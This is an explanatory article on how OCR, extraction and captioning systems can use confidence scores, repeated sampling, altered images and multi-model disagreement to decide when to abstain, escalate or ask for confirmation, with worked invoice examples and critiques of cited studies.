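# Using disagreement and low confidence to decide when AI extraction and captioning systems should abstain, escalate or ask

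## What it means for a system to decline an answer

Businesses, hospitals and public offices receive much of their information as pictures of text, such as scanned invoices, photographed receipts and faxed forms. An extraction model turns a document or image like these into text or named values, such as an invoice total or a due date. The older method uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the picture into machine-readable text, then picks out the values with rules or a second model. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text, can do both jobs in one pass. VLMs also write captions, which describe a photograph or chart for a blind reader, a search index or another program.

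Other software usually acts on an extraction system's output. An accounting program, for example, schedules a payment for whatever total it receives, often before anyone has seen the invoice. The extraction system therefore needs a way to hold back readings that are likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction or, in the older literature, classification with a reject option.

### Why a wrong value is worse than a gap

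Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, contrasts a misread letter in a paragraph of small print, which rarely matters, with an amount of 1,250.00 that is read as 12,500.00 or a payment that loses its minus sign. The usual measure of OCR quality, the character error rate, counts the edits needed to correct the text, so a lost minus sign counts the same as one wrong letter in a street name.

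A payment program can detect an empty field and stop, but it cannot detect a wrong total such as 12,500.00 when the format and size are plausible, so the error passes into the ledger and the bank transfer. VLMs make such errors harder to catch because they generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, and can turn a smudged total into a clean number that fits the rest of the page. Under Lonkar's definition, a plausible value inferred from context is not a successful transcription, even if it is correct, and the output should mark it as inferred.

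Blank fields also do harm if the next program treats an empty string as zero. Lonkar's scheme keeps missing, illegible and not-applicable values as separate states. A system that declines an answer needs a label like these so that downstream software can distinguish "no discount on this invoice" from "could not read the discount".

### Four outcomes

For each output, the system has four options. It can accept the reading and release it. It can abstain and release no answer for that input. It can escalate the input to a more capable model or to a person. Or it can ask for confirmation, presenting the reading as a proposal that takes effect only once a person approves it. Abstaining, escalating and asking are all ways of declining, because no value takes effect based on the first reading alone.

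Suppose a company's system reads 10,000 invoice fields a day and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. The system gives each reading a confidence score, which is meant to rank readings by how likely they are to be correct. It accepts every reading that scores above a threshold and declines the rest. If it accepts 8,000 fields and 1% of these are wrong, 80 errors pass. The 2,000 declined fields contain the other 420 errors and 1,580 correct readings, so a clerk who checks them will find that nearly four in five are right.

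Three quantities describe this result. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system releases an answer, here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among released answers, here 1%. Marginal risk is the number of released errors divided by the number of all inputs, including declined ones, here 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. The two risks are similar when coverage is high but can differ widely when it is low. If the system released only 100 of the 10,000 fields and got half of them wrong, its marginal risk would fall to 0.5% while its selective risk would rise to 50%. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, suggest using marginal risk when there is a fixed limit on total harm, and selective risk when only low-risk cases should be released.

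### The risk-coverage curve

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. Its shape matters because declining more answers has diminishing returns.

Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, drew an early version of this curve at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). More than 25 organisations had run their OCR systems on 58,646 handprinted digits and submitted a confidence score for each. The systems used quite different algorithms, yet nearly all showed the same pattern: the chance that the next rejected digit was actually wrong fell in proportion to the errors still left among the accepted ones. The pattern held well up to a rejection rate of about 15%. Carried over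 to the invoice fields, and stretched somewhat beyond that range, it gives these figures:

| Fields declined | Coverage | Errors released | Selective risk | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 200 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 80 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 70% | 32 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The first thousand declined fields contain 300 errors, the second thousand 120 and the third 48. A system that declined fields at random would stay at 5% selective risk however many it declined, and a perfect system would decline exactly the 500 wrong readings.

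Geist read 10,000 of the digits himself and marked the ambiguous ones with a question mark, and the results showed how far real systems were from perfect. He declined 1.22% of the digits and misread 0.35% of the rest, less than a quarter of the best machine's error rate at the same rejection rate. Before any rejection, with every question mark counted as an error, his error rate was 1.57% and the best machine's was 1.56%, so much of his advantage came from recognising which digits to decline.

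A steep curve means little without the error rate before rejection. In the same data, one entrant's rejection looked unusually efficient, but for 90% of the digits it rejected, the system had deliberately submitted an illegal character. Rejecting these guaranteed errors made its rejection look efficient, but submitting them had raised its error rate before rejection.

The quality of the score is often summarized by AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random correct output above a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; the curve in the table has an AUROC of about 0.91. AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to performance at the threshold a company actually uses. If we know only that 80% of the invoice fields pass at 1% error, the AUROC could be anywhere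 between 0.70 and 0.97. Where it falls in that range depends on how the score orders fields within the accepted group and within the declined group, which doesn't affect that day's payments.

### Chow's rule

Where on the curve should the company stop? Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the basic answer: decline when the chance of error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of declining. If *q* is the chance that a reading is correct, *L* the cost of a wrong value and *c* the cost of declining, the system declines when

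(1 − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

Chow's own version treated all errors as equally costly, and later work extended it to errors of different kinds.

If a wrong field costs the company $50 on average, and a clerk's check costs $1 and always finds the right value, the system should decline any field with more than a 2% chance of error. On the curve in the table, that means declining about 3,400 fields a day and letting about 22 errors through. Declining only 2,000 is too few because the 2% limit applies to each field. The accepted fields would be wrong only 1% of the time on average, but those just above the threshold would be wrong about 7% of the time. The 80% split is right only if an error costs about 14 times as much as a check.

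The cost of an error also differs between fields. A wrong bank account number may send the whole payment to the wrong account, while a wrong contact name leads only to a phone call, so a single threshold for every field will generally be too strict for some and too loose for others. Lonkar adds that the clerk also makes mistakes. If a share *r* of reviewed fields is still wrong after review, review is worthwhile only when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. With *r* at 1%, the cut-off in the example rises from a 2% chance of error to 3%. If reviewers make enough mistakes or cost enough, the right-hand side reaches zero and no field is worth sending to them.

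Many organisations cannot put a price on an error, particularly when errors harm patients and declining adds to staff costs. They can instead set a ceiling on selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage that their staff can support and minimise risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that both of these formulations, and the one that prices errors, lead to the same kind of strategy. It ranks inputs by expected loss, accepts those below a threshold, declines those above it and, if necessary, randomises the decision for those exactly on it.

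This result lowers the demands on the confidence score. To apply Chow's rule directly, the system needs the true chance of error for each reading, and a score that is off by a factor of two will put the threshold in the wrong place. To meet a target for risk or coverage, it needs only a score that ranks the readings correctly, because labelled examples can then be used to set the threshold, in some methods with a statistical guarantee. No theorem guarantees that the ranking is correct, though. Lonkar points out that selective risk need not fall as the threshold rises, so this should be checked on real documents.

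### From character readers to neural networks

The reject option began with machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) dealt with characters spoiled by worn type or by noise in the reading device. It treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory, in which the designer assigns a weight to each consequence in advance and the machine minimises the expected total. It also offered the alternative of minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate, so from the start designers could choose between weighting errors and fixing how often the system declines. Chow's 1970 paper gave a general account of the trade-off between errors and rejections. It showed that in an optimum system the error rate can be calculated directly from the reject function, which describes how much the system declines at each threshold.

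In 1997 Jonathan Fiscus of NIST presented ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), which aligned the transcripts of several speech recognisers word by word and took a vote at each position. Its purpose was to produce a better transcript, but the alignment also shows where the recognisers differ, and a system can use those differences to decide what to withhold.

Machine-learning research returned to the reject option around 2010, when Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied the trade-off between risk and coverage directly, without setting explicit penalties. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), they considered the penalty for rejection too hard to quantify in many cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) then applied the approach to modern networks. Its method leaves a trained network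 unchanged and finds a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a chosen level with high confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on image classification and counted every error as equally bad.

Extraction and captioning are harder to fit into this framework. A digit reader chooses among ten labels and can give a probability for each, but an invoice total has no such short list of possible values. A caption may contain six claims, one of which is false. Even deciding whether two readings match is harder, since "1.250,00 EUR" and "€1,250.00" are the same amount in different formats.

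### Why strong models still need to decline

Better models have not yet removed the need for systems to decline some answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a group counted as passed only if the model got all four variants right on repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. When success within four tries was enough, all five scored 100%.

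Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026) gives part of the breakdown in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, with misjudged positions, directions or paths at 31% and miscounted objects at 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. At least one of five models had failed each seed question when the test was being assembled, so the figures overstate how often a model would make mistakes on an ordinary invoice. They do show that the remaining errors in strong models are concentrated in visual perception, which extraction and captioning depend on. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions ranging from OCR to tracking moving objects, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people do reliably.

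Small error rates also add up over a document. If errors were independent, an invoice with 20 fields would be entirely correct 54% of the time at 97% accuracy per field, and 36% of the time at 95%, the accuracy in the running example.

The inconsistency behind the gap between 100% and 85.8% can help a system decide which answers to withhold. A model that succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next gives different answers to the same question, and software can detect the difference without knowing which answer is right. Other errors are harder to catch this way. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 visual tasks. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. A shared cause does not always produce the same wrong answer, but when it does, the models agree, and a system that checks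 only for disagreement will release the error.

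## Confidence signals from a single model

The threshold in the invoice example needs a confidence score for each field, which a model that writes text does not directly supply. Software can get one by reading the probabilities the model computes while writing, asking the model how sure it is, running it several times on the same image, or running it on slightly altered copies. None of these methods needs a second model, but a mistake the model makes every time can get a high score from all of them.

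### Token log-probability and entropy

A VLM writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image and the text so far. The probability of a whole string is the product of its token probabilities, and software adds their logarithms instead of multiplying. Because long strings would score low merely for being long, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, use the geometric mean:

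confidence = exp[(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*]

Averaging token probabilities can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a model writes an amount in ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, for a smudged digit, with a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.92, which looks safe, but the probability of the whole string is only 0.46, so the lowest token probability is worth recording too. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), a study of invoice fields, records the minimum, the 10th percentile and the standard deviation alongside the mean.

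Token entropy describes how the model spread its probability over all the candidates at a step:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If the model gives "1" and "7" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives "1" a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over 50 other tokens, the entropy is 3.8 bits. The log-probability of "1" is the same in both cases, so only entropy distinguishes uncertainty between two digits from uncertainty spread over many tokens. If a service returns only the few most likely tokens at each step, its users can only approximate the entropy.

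Both numbers depend on the image and the preceding text, but they do not show how much each contributed. A total that fits the line items above it may receive a high probability even if its digits are illegible. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLMs with two traditional OCR systems on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic in which characters had been altered. Every VLM deviated more from the printed text than either OCR system did.

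The probabilities can also saturate. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) asked a compressed 7-billion-parameter VLM 2,000 questions about photographs. The model's confidence stayed at about 0.999 throughout, but only 55.6% of its answers were right, so no threshold on that score could usefully separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a grade such as "fairly confident". Researchers call this verbalized confidence. It works with any model that follows instructions, including commercial ones that do not reveal token probabilities.

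Small VLMs are bad at stating how confident they are. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two of them on 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels, and repeated the test with blur, glare, compression and other damage. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the darkest images, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87. The other model, SmolVLM, produced a usable confidence score in only one of five trial attempts.

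The mean token probability from Qwen2-VL-2B was much more informative than stated confidence in most conditions. Under the heaviest glare, compression, blur and resampling, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, against 0.50 to 0.88 for stated confidence, though each figure is based on only 5 to 13 errors. In the darkest images token probability failed as well. Its AUROC was 0.62, with a margin of error that includes chance. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before running the model, because neither score detects this failure.

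Stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested three formats on five small language models: a number, a five-step verbal scale, and a choice to answer or pass when wrong answers cost points. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the number format, the models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. In 26.8% of those cases, the same model passed on the question when allowed to. An operator who rewords the prompt should therefore expect to reset the threshold.

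The software can also measure confidence without having the model state a number, by asking it whether its answer is correct and reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) divide the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two.

Stated confidence is more useful from larger models and models that reason at length, at least on text. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that stated confidence ranked the claims in long answers from a 120-billion-parameter model better than any score based on log-probability. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) obtained average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74, depending on the subject, from a single stated confidence score. Neither study had models read document images. On invoice fields, Kumar found that stated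 confidence, log-probability and sample agreement were all weak signals, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A model can choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. It may then give different answers when asked the same question several times. Self-consistency is the share of these answers that match the most common one. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the city of Paris" count as one answer, and then computes the entropy over the groups.

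Grouping by meaning is risky for extraction because similar phrases, such as "50 mph" and "60 mph", can have different consequences. Yao and colleagues instead score agreement by the average share of matching characters. But 1,250.00 and 1,260.00 also score as nearly the same on that measure, so for amounts, converting both readings to a standard format and requiring an exact match is safer.

Yao and colleagues compared these signals on four sets of questions about text in images and video. They chose each threshold on separate validation data, then measured how often the system made the right decision, answering when it was right and abstaining when it was wrong:

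| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Stated confidence | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Agreement of five samples | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Probe on hidden states | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The probe in the last row is a set of small classifiers trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. It did best on the kind of data it was trained on. When Yao and colleagues trained it for Qwen on charts, maps and web pages and tested it on the other three sets, its share of right decisions fell from 76.3% to 53.7%. Sample agreement, with its threshold chosen on the same data, reached 68.0% on those three sets.

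Sample agreement is a coarse score because five samples allow only a handful of values. Many readings tie at full agreement, where no threshold can separate them. Adding stated confidence breaks some of the ties. Del and colleagues averaged the two signals over two samples and reached an AUROC of 0.84 on mathematics, compared with 0.81 for stated confidence alone and 0.79 for agreement alone, both with eight samples.

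### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if readings marked 90% are right 90% of the time. It ranks well if right readings tend to score higher than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A score can be calibrated without ranking well, and it can rank well without being calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to every answer. That score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Conversely, halving every score in a perfect ranking ruins the calibration but keeps the order. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about adding a constant to every score.

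The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A score that always stays near the average accuracy has a low expected calibration error (ECE). Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions and found an ECE of 0.037 for stated confidence, after mapping the verbal scale to probabilities, and 0.070 for sample agreement. Choosing by ECE would therefore have favored stated confidence, but sample agreement was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It had twice the resolution, a measure of how far the accuracy in each bin departs from the overall accuracy, and a lower mean squared error, 0.147 against 0.171.

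Xie and colleagues found many cases where a model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well but were poorly calibrated. When Qwen3-4B judged its own answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.83 but the ECE was 0.26, because its scores bunched near 0 and 1. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training, which keeps raising the probability of whatever earns a reward, even when its advantage is slight. A further round of ordinary supervised training cut the model's average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88.

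An operator who cannot retrain the model can correct its calibration by using labelled examples to learn what accuracy each raw score corresponds to. If the correction keeps the scores in the same order, it does not change how well they rank the outputs. It may also fail when the images differ from those it was fitted on. A correction that Ferdous fitted on clean photographs reduced the ECE in most conditions but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 in the darkest images.

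Calibration matters mainly for applying Chow's rule directly, but if confidence scores don't separate correct answers from wrong ones well, any rule must discard many correct answers to remove the errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with 25% errors and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

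### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, but doesn't check them against the page. If a smudge leaves the model split 60 to 40 between "1" and "7", five samples will all agree only 9% of the time, so sampling usually reveals the uncertainty. But if the model reads a worn "7" as "1" with a probability of 0.99, five samples will agree on the wrong digit 95% of the time, and a hundred samples would only estimate the 0.99 more precisely. This is a systematic error, which recurs each time the same model reads the same input.

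In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent and varying errors on trivia and science questions. They drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original. Across four language models, semantic entropy detected varying errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROCs for self-consistent errors were only 0.36 to 0.54, about the level of chance.

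That failure is partly built into the definition, since errors selected for agreement must have low entropy. The other signals weakened too, which is more telling. The AUROC of token probability dropped from 0.65–0.86 on varying errors to 0.46–0.63 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to detect by sampling.

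*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap with a correctness probe. The researchers took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and MedicalQA (medicine). Four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered each question once, then ten more times at a higher randomness setting. The researchers used the ten extra answers to calculate semantic entropy. The probe was a logistic regression that used a model's internal state just before it began to answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. A second logistic regression combined the probe's output with the entropy into one score.

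The benefit was clearest for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. Many of its answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, but the probe gave them different scores. The AUROC rose from 0.84 with entropy alone to 0.91 with both. For Gemma-3-4B on the same questions, Phillips and colleagues set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30%. The actual error rate missed the target by an average of 21.5 percentage points with entropy alone and 5.7 with the combined score.

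The title overstates the full results. The combined score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in only five of the 12 pairings of model and question set. For Ministral-8B on MedicalQA it was much lower, at 0.63 against 0.77. Each test set had about 150 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. Adding the probe to plain token log-probability helped more consistently, raising the average AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.65 to 0.81.

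However, AUROC does not capture everything the probe adds. For Ministral-8B on BioASQ, combining the probe with entropy gave a slightly lower AUROC than entropy alone, but it also reduced the lowest error rate achievable at useful coverage, which with entropy alone had stayed above 15%. An operator with labelled examples and access to the model's internal state has good reason to test a probe, especially if the model often repeats its wrong answers.

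### Agreement among altered images

Another way to expose a repeated error is to change the input. If a reading depends on exactly how the pixels fall, a small shift may change it, whereas text that is plainly visible should survive. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, built a release rule on this idea, the Geometric Risk Controller. It needs no access to the model's probabilities and works on crops that contain a word or a short piece of text:

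1. The controller makes five views of the crop: the original and four copies with small shifts, changes of cropping or changes of scale. The model reads each view with the same prompt and without random sampling.
2. It removes differences of spacing and, where appropriate, letter case. It then discards any reading too long for the visible lettering. At least three readings must remain.
3. It finds the most common string among them, and abstains if there is a tie.
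4. It checks the support for that string. At the default setting, at least half of the remaining readings must match it exactly.
5. It measures how far each reading is from the common string, as the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer of the two. The average must not exceed 0.4.

Suppose a sign reads BAKERY, and the model returns BAKERY three times, BAKERS once and a 40-character string once. The length check removes the 40-character string. Three of the remaining four readings match, for 75% support, and the average distance is about 0.04, so the controller releases BAKERY.

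At the default setting, the length check and the vote decide nearly every outcome, and the cap on distance rarely matters. If three of five readings match, the other two can raise the average distance to 0.4 at most, which still passes. The cap can block a release only when exactly four readings remain, two of them match and the other two are almost entirely different.

Gong and colleagues tested three models on two standard sets of word images, IIIT5K and ICDAR 2013, and the controller released between 89.0% and 96.2% of the crops. They counted an error as catastrophic if correcting it would take at least twice as many edits as the true text has characters. This can happen only when the output is at least twice as long as the text, so these are runaway errors. They also set a threshold on mean token log-probability to give similar coverage. On IIIT5K, the rates per thousand released outputs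 were:

| Model | Coverage with controller | Runaway errors, nothing withheld | With log-probability threshold | With controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 89.5% | 33.7 | 19.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma3 | 94.9% | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.7% | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

For LLaVA-Phi3, runaway outputs fell from about 101 in 3,000 crops to about one. The gain is much smaller for GLM-OCR, a model built for reading text. Its released outputs averaged a character error rate of 4.0% with the controller and 4.4% with the log-probability threshold.

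The comparison with log-probability is also flawed, because the error rates with and without selection must come from different sets of crops. On ICDAR 2013, GLM-OCR makes 5.8 runaway errors per thousand after log-probability selection but only 1.8 when no crops are withheld, and withholding crops cannot create errors.

Three views took 2.7 times as long as a single pass, five took 4.5 times as long, and seven took 6.3 times as long. Using three views instead of five lowered LLaVA-Phi3's coverage on IIIT5K to 85.4%, while using seven gave almost the same results as five. Gong and colleagues suggest using the controller only for uncertain or valuable crops.

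The controller stopped nearly all of LLaVA-Phi3's runaway output on IIIT5K but only about one in five of its ordinary misreadings. The model's readings exactly matched the true text for 76.69% of the crops the controller accepted and 13.22% of those it declined. For every 1,000 crops, the controller released 895 readings, about 209 of them wrong, and withheld 105, about 91 of them wrong. About 33 of those 91 would be runaway outputs, so it withheld about 58 of the 266 ordinary misreadings.

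At least half of the valid views agreed on each of those 209 wrong strings, so the errors persisted despite the shifts and changes of scale. A single wrong digit in a bank account number could pass the vote in the same way. The strictest setting, which requires every valid view to agree, cut LLaVA-Phi3's coverage to 67.7% and still cannot catch a misreading that the model repeats in all five views.

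## Comparing the outputs of several models

Comparing the outputs of different models may reveal a misreading that one model repeats in every view of an image. The comparison requires only the outputs, so it also works with commercial services that do not provide token probabilities. However, every input must be read at least one more time, and the method needs a rule to distinguish differences in format from differences in value. It also misses every error that the models have in common.

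### Canonical forms

Software first converts each reading to a standard form, so that differences in format do not count as disagreement. It can convert an amount to a signed whole number of cents with a currency code, so that "€1,250.00" and "1.250,00 EUR" both become +125000 EUR. Few changes to an invoice number are safe beyond removing stray spaces and using one kind of dash. Leading zeros should stay, because 00417 and 417 may be different invoices.

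Unless extra wording is removed before answers are compared, correct readings can look like conflicts. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs on questions about text in images. For one question about a receipt, other models answered "11.90" while GPT-4o gave the same amount in a full sentence, so a character-by-character comparison rated the answers as very different. Before the researchers removed such wording, GPT-4o was right on 83.3% of the questions where its answer closely matched a reference model's. Afterwards, that figure was 92.8%.

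Normalizing too much is more dangerous, because it can erase a real conflict. A rule that deletes all punctuation turns 1,250.00 and 12,500.0 into the same six digits. A rule that replaces the letter O with a zero can merge two account codes. Some strings have no safe canonical form. "03/04/2026" can mean March 4 or April 3, and "1.250" can mean one and a quarter or one thousand two hundred and fifty. If two models both return "1.250", they agree on the characters, but the software still has to determine the amount from the supplier's country or the rest of the page, and should abstain if it can't.

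A value from one model and a blank from another also count as a disagreement. So do "missing" and "illegible", since only "illegible" means that the page has text to read.

### Exact match, edit distance and embeddings

Suppose three models read an invoice number as INV-10482, INV-10482 and INV-10432. The Geometric Risk Controller uses edit distance, which is the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer string. The distance between the two matching readings is 0, and the distance from each of them to the third is one edit in nine characters, or 0.11. The mean over the three pairs is 0.07, which would be a close match for a paragraph of text, but one wrong digit in an invoice number could make the company pay the wrong invoice. Identifiers, amounts and dates should therefore match exactly after canonicalisation, and any mismatch should count as full disagreement.

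Edit distance suits running text, where two good transcriptions of a long page will rarely match in every character. It is also fast to compute. Zhang and colleagues needed about 0.2 milliseconds to compare two 1,000-character texts. The alignment used to calculate it shows where the texts differ, so software can pick out the numbers and names in a paragraph and check those for exact matches.

Software has to compare free-text answers by meaning. A text encoder turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and the software measures the angle between two embeddings. As with semantic entropy, answers that differ only in a number may count as nearly the same.

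| What the models read | Canonical form | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice or account number | Same characters, uniform spaces and dashes | Exact match |
| Amount | Signed whole number of cents, currency code | Exact match |
| Date | Year, month, day, if the order is known | Exact match |
| Paragraph of text | Uniform spaces and line breaks | Edit distance, plus exact match on numbers and names |
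| Answer in free wording | Introductory phrases removed | Embeddings, plus exact match on numbers and names |

Zhang and colleagues showed that combining models' answers can lower scores when the method doesn't suit the task. They combined the answers of three VLMs in several ways and compared the results with the best single model, which scored 87.5 on questions about documents. Grouping answers by embedding scored 78.7. ROVER-style word-by-word voting scored 50.7, and on mathematical questions it fell from 40.0 to 3.2, because differently phrased answers do not line up word for word.

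### Scoring agreement on a whole page

A page of text normally has one correct transcription and a great many wrong ones, so correct readings should resemble each other while errors scatter. Zhang and colleagues built a score on this idea, and the computer-vision conference CVPR published *Consensus Entropy* in 2026. The full system works as follows:

1. Several VLMs read the same image independently.
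2. Software measures how similar each pair of readings is, by edit distance for transcription and formulas and by embeddings for more complex questions.
3. It condenses the similarities into one disagreement score, meant to be low when the readings agree.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold, usually 0.5, the software aligns the readings and merges them token by token. Each model's vote counts for more the closer its reading is to the others.
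5. If the score is above the threshold, a stronger VLM receives the image together with all the readings and writes a new answer.

The score needs no training and no labelled examples, although choosing the threshold does take some development data.

The formula printed for step 3 runs backwards. It measures the similarity of each reading to the first one,

*s* = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string),

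divides each similarity by the sum of them all to get a share *p*, and takes the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, and the shares are equal when all the readings match:

| Three readings of the invoice number | Similarity to the first | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 1, 1 | 1.099 |
| One digit differs in the third | 1, 1, 0.89 | 1.097 |
| The third has no characters in common | 1, 1, 0 | 0.693 |
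| No two have any characters in common | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The paper's worked example has the same problem. Two identical readings and one near-match score 1.09, just under the maximum of 1.10 (ln 3). The paper gives two identical outputs a score of 0, but the formula gives 0.69. Another equation sums values over character positions, so a long text would score higher than a short one that matched equally well.

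The experiments make sense only if the score rises with disagreement, as an average of pairwise edit distances does. Accuracy rose as the researchers lowered the threshold, and GPT-4o's wordy answers raised the score. But the appendix's case studies list a score of 0.99 for a page that people rated as perfect and 0.02 for one they rated as mostly wrong, even though the accompanying key treats anything below 0.3 as strong consensus. Those two scores seem to measure similarity instead. Anyone who implements the method should use the average distance and check that identical readings score 0.

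Even in that form, the score is unsafe to use on single fields. The three invoice numbers have a score of 0.07, far below the threshold of 0.5, so the system would release the majority reading, INV-10482.

### Comparing readings or asking a judge

A common alternative is to have a second model grade how well the transcription matches the page. Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on 1,000 PDF pages that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had transcribed. People had sorted the transcriptions into four quality bands, from perfect to mostly incorrect. In one test, a reference model graded each transcription. In the other, the same model transcribed the page itself, and software measured the distance between the two texts. They scored both methods by F1, which is high for a band only if the method finds most of the pages that belong in it and includes few others.

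| Reference model | Overall F1: judge | Overall F1: comparison | Perfect pages: judge | Perfect pages: comparison | Worst pages: judge | Worst pages: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.1 | 51.3 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 54.7 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39.8 | 51.0 | 72.3 | 66.1 | 52.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 57.3 | 48.2 | 65.4 |

The paper's abstract advertises a gain of 42.1%, which is the rise from 36.1 to 51.3 with the smallest reference model. The gains with the other two were 28% and 20%. (The overall figure is elsewhere the average of the four bands, which for GPT-4o would be 50.4, so the 48.0 may be a misprint.)

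The results for each quality band matter more than the average. Comparison was clearly better at finding the worst pages, whichever reference model it used. But a system that releases pages without review has to recognise the perfect ones, and comparison lost 6 points on those with Qwen2-VL-72B and 15 with GPT-4o. One likely reason is that two correct transcriptions of a table or formula can use different markup, which edit distance counts as disagreement. An operator could therefore decline a page because of a large distance, but require other evidence as well as a small distance before releasing one.

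In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-72B's outputs, the disagreement score distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for judges. Most of the single-model signals scored well below 0.92, but they were tested on different data.

### What routing on disagreement adds

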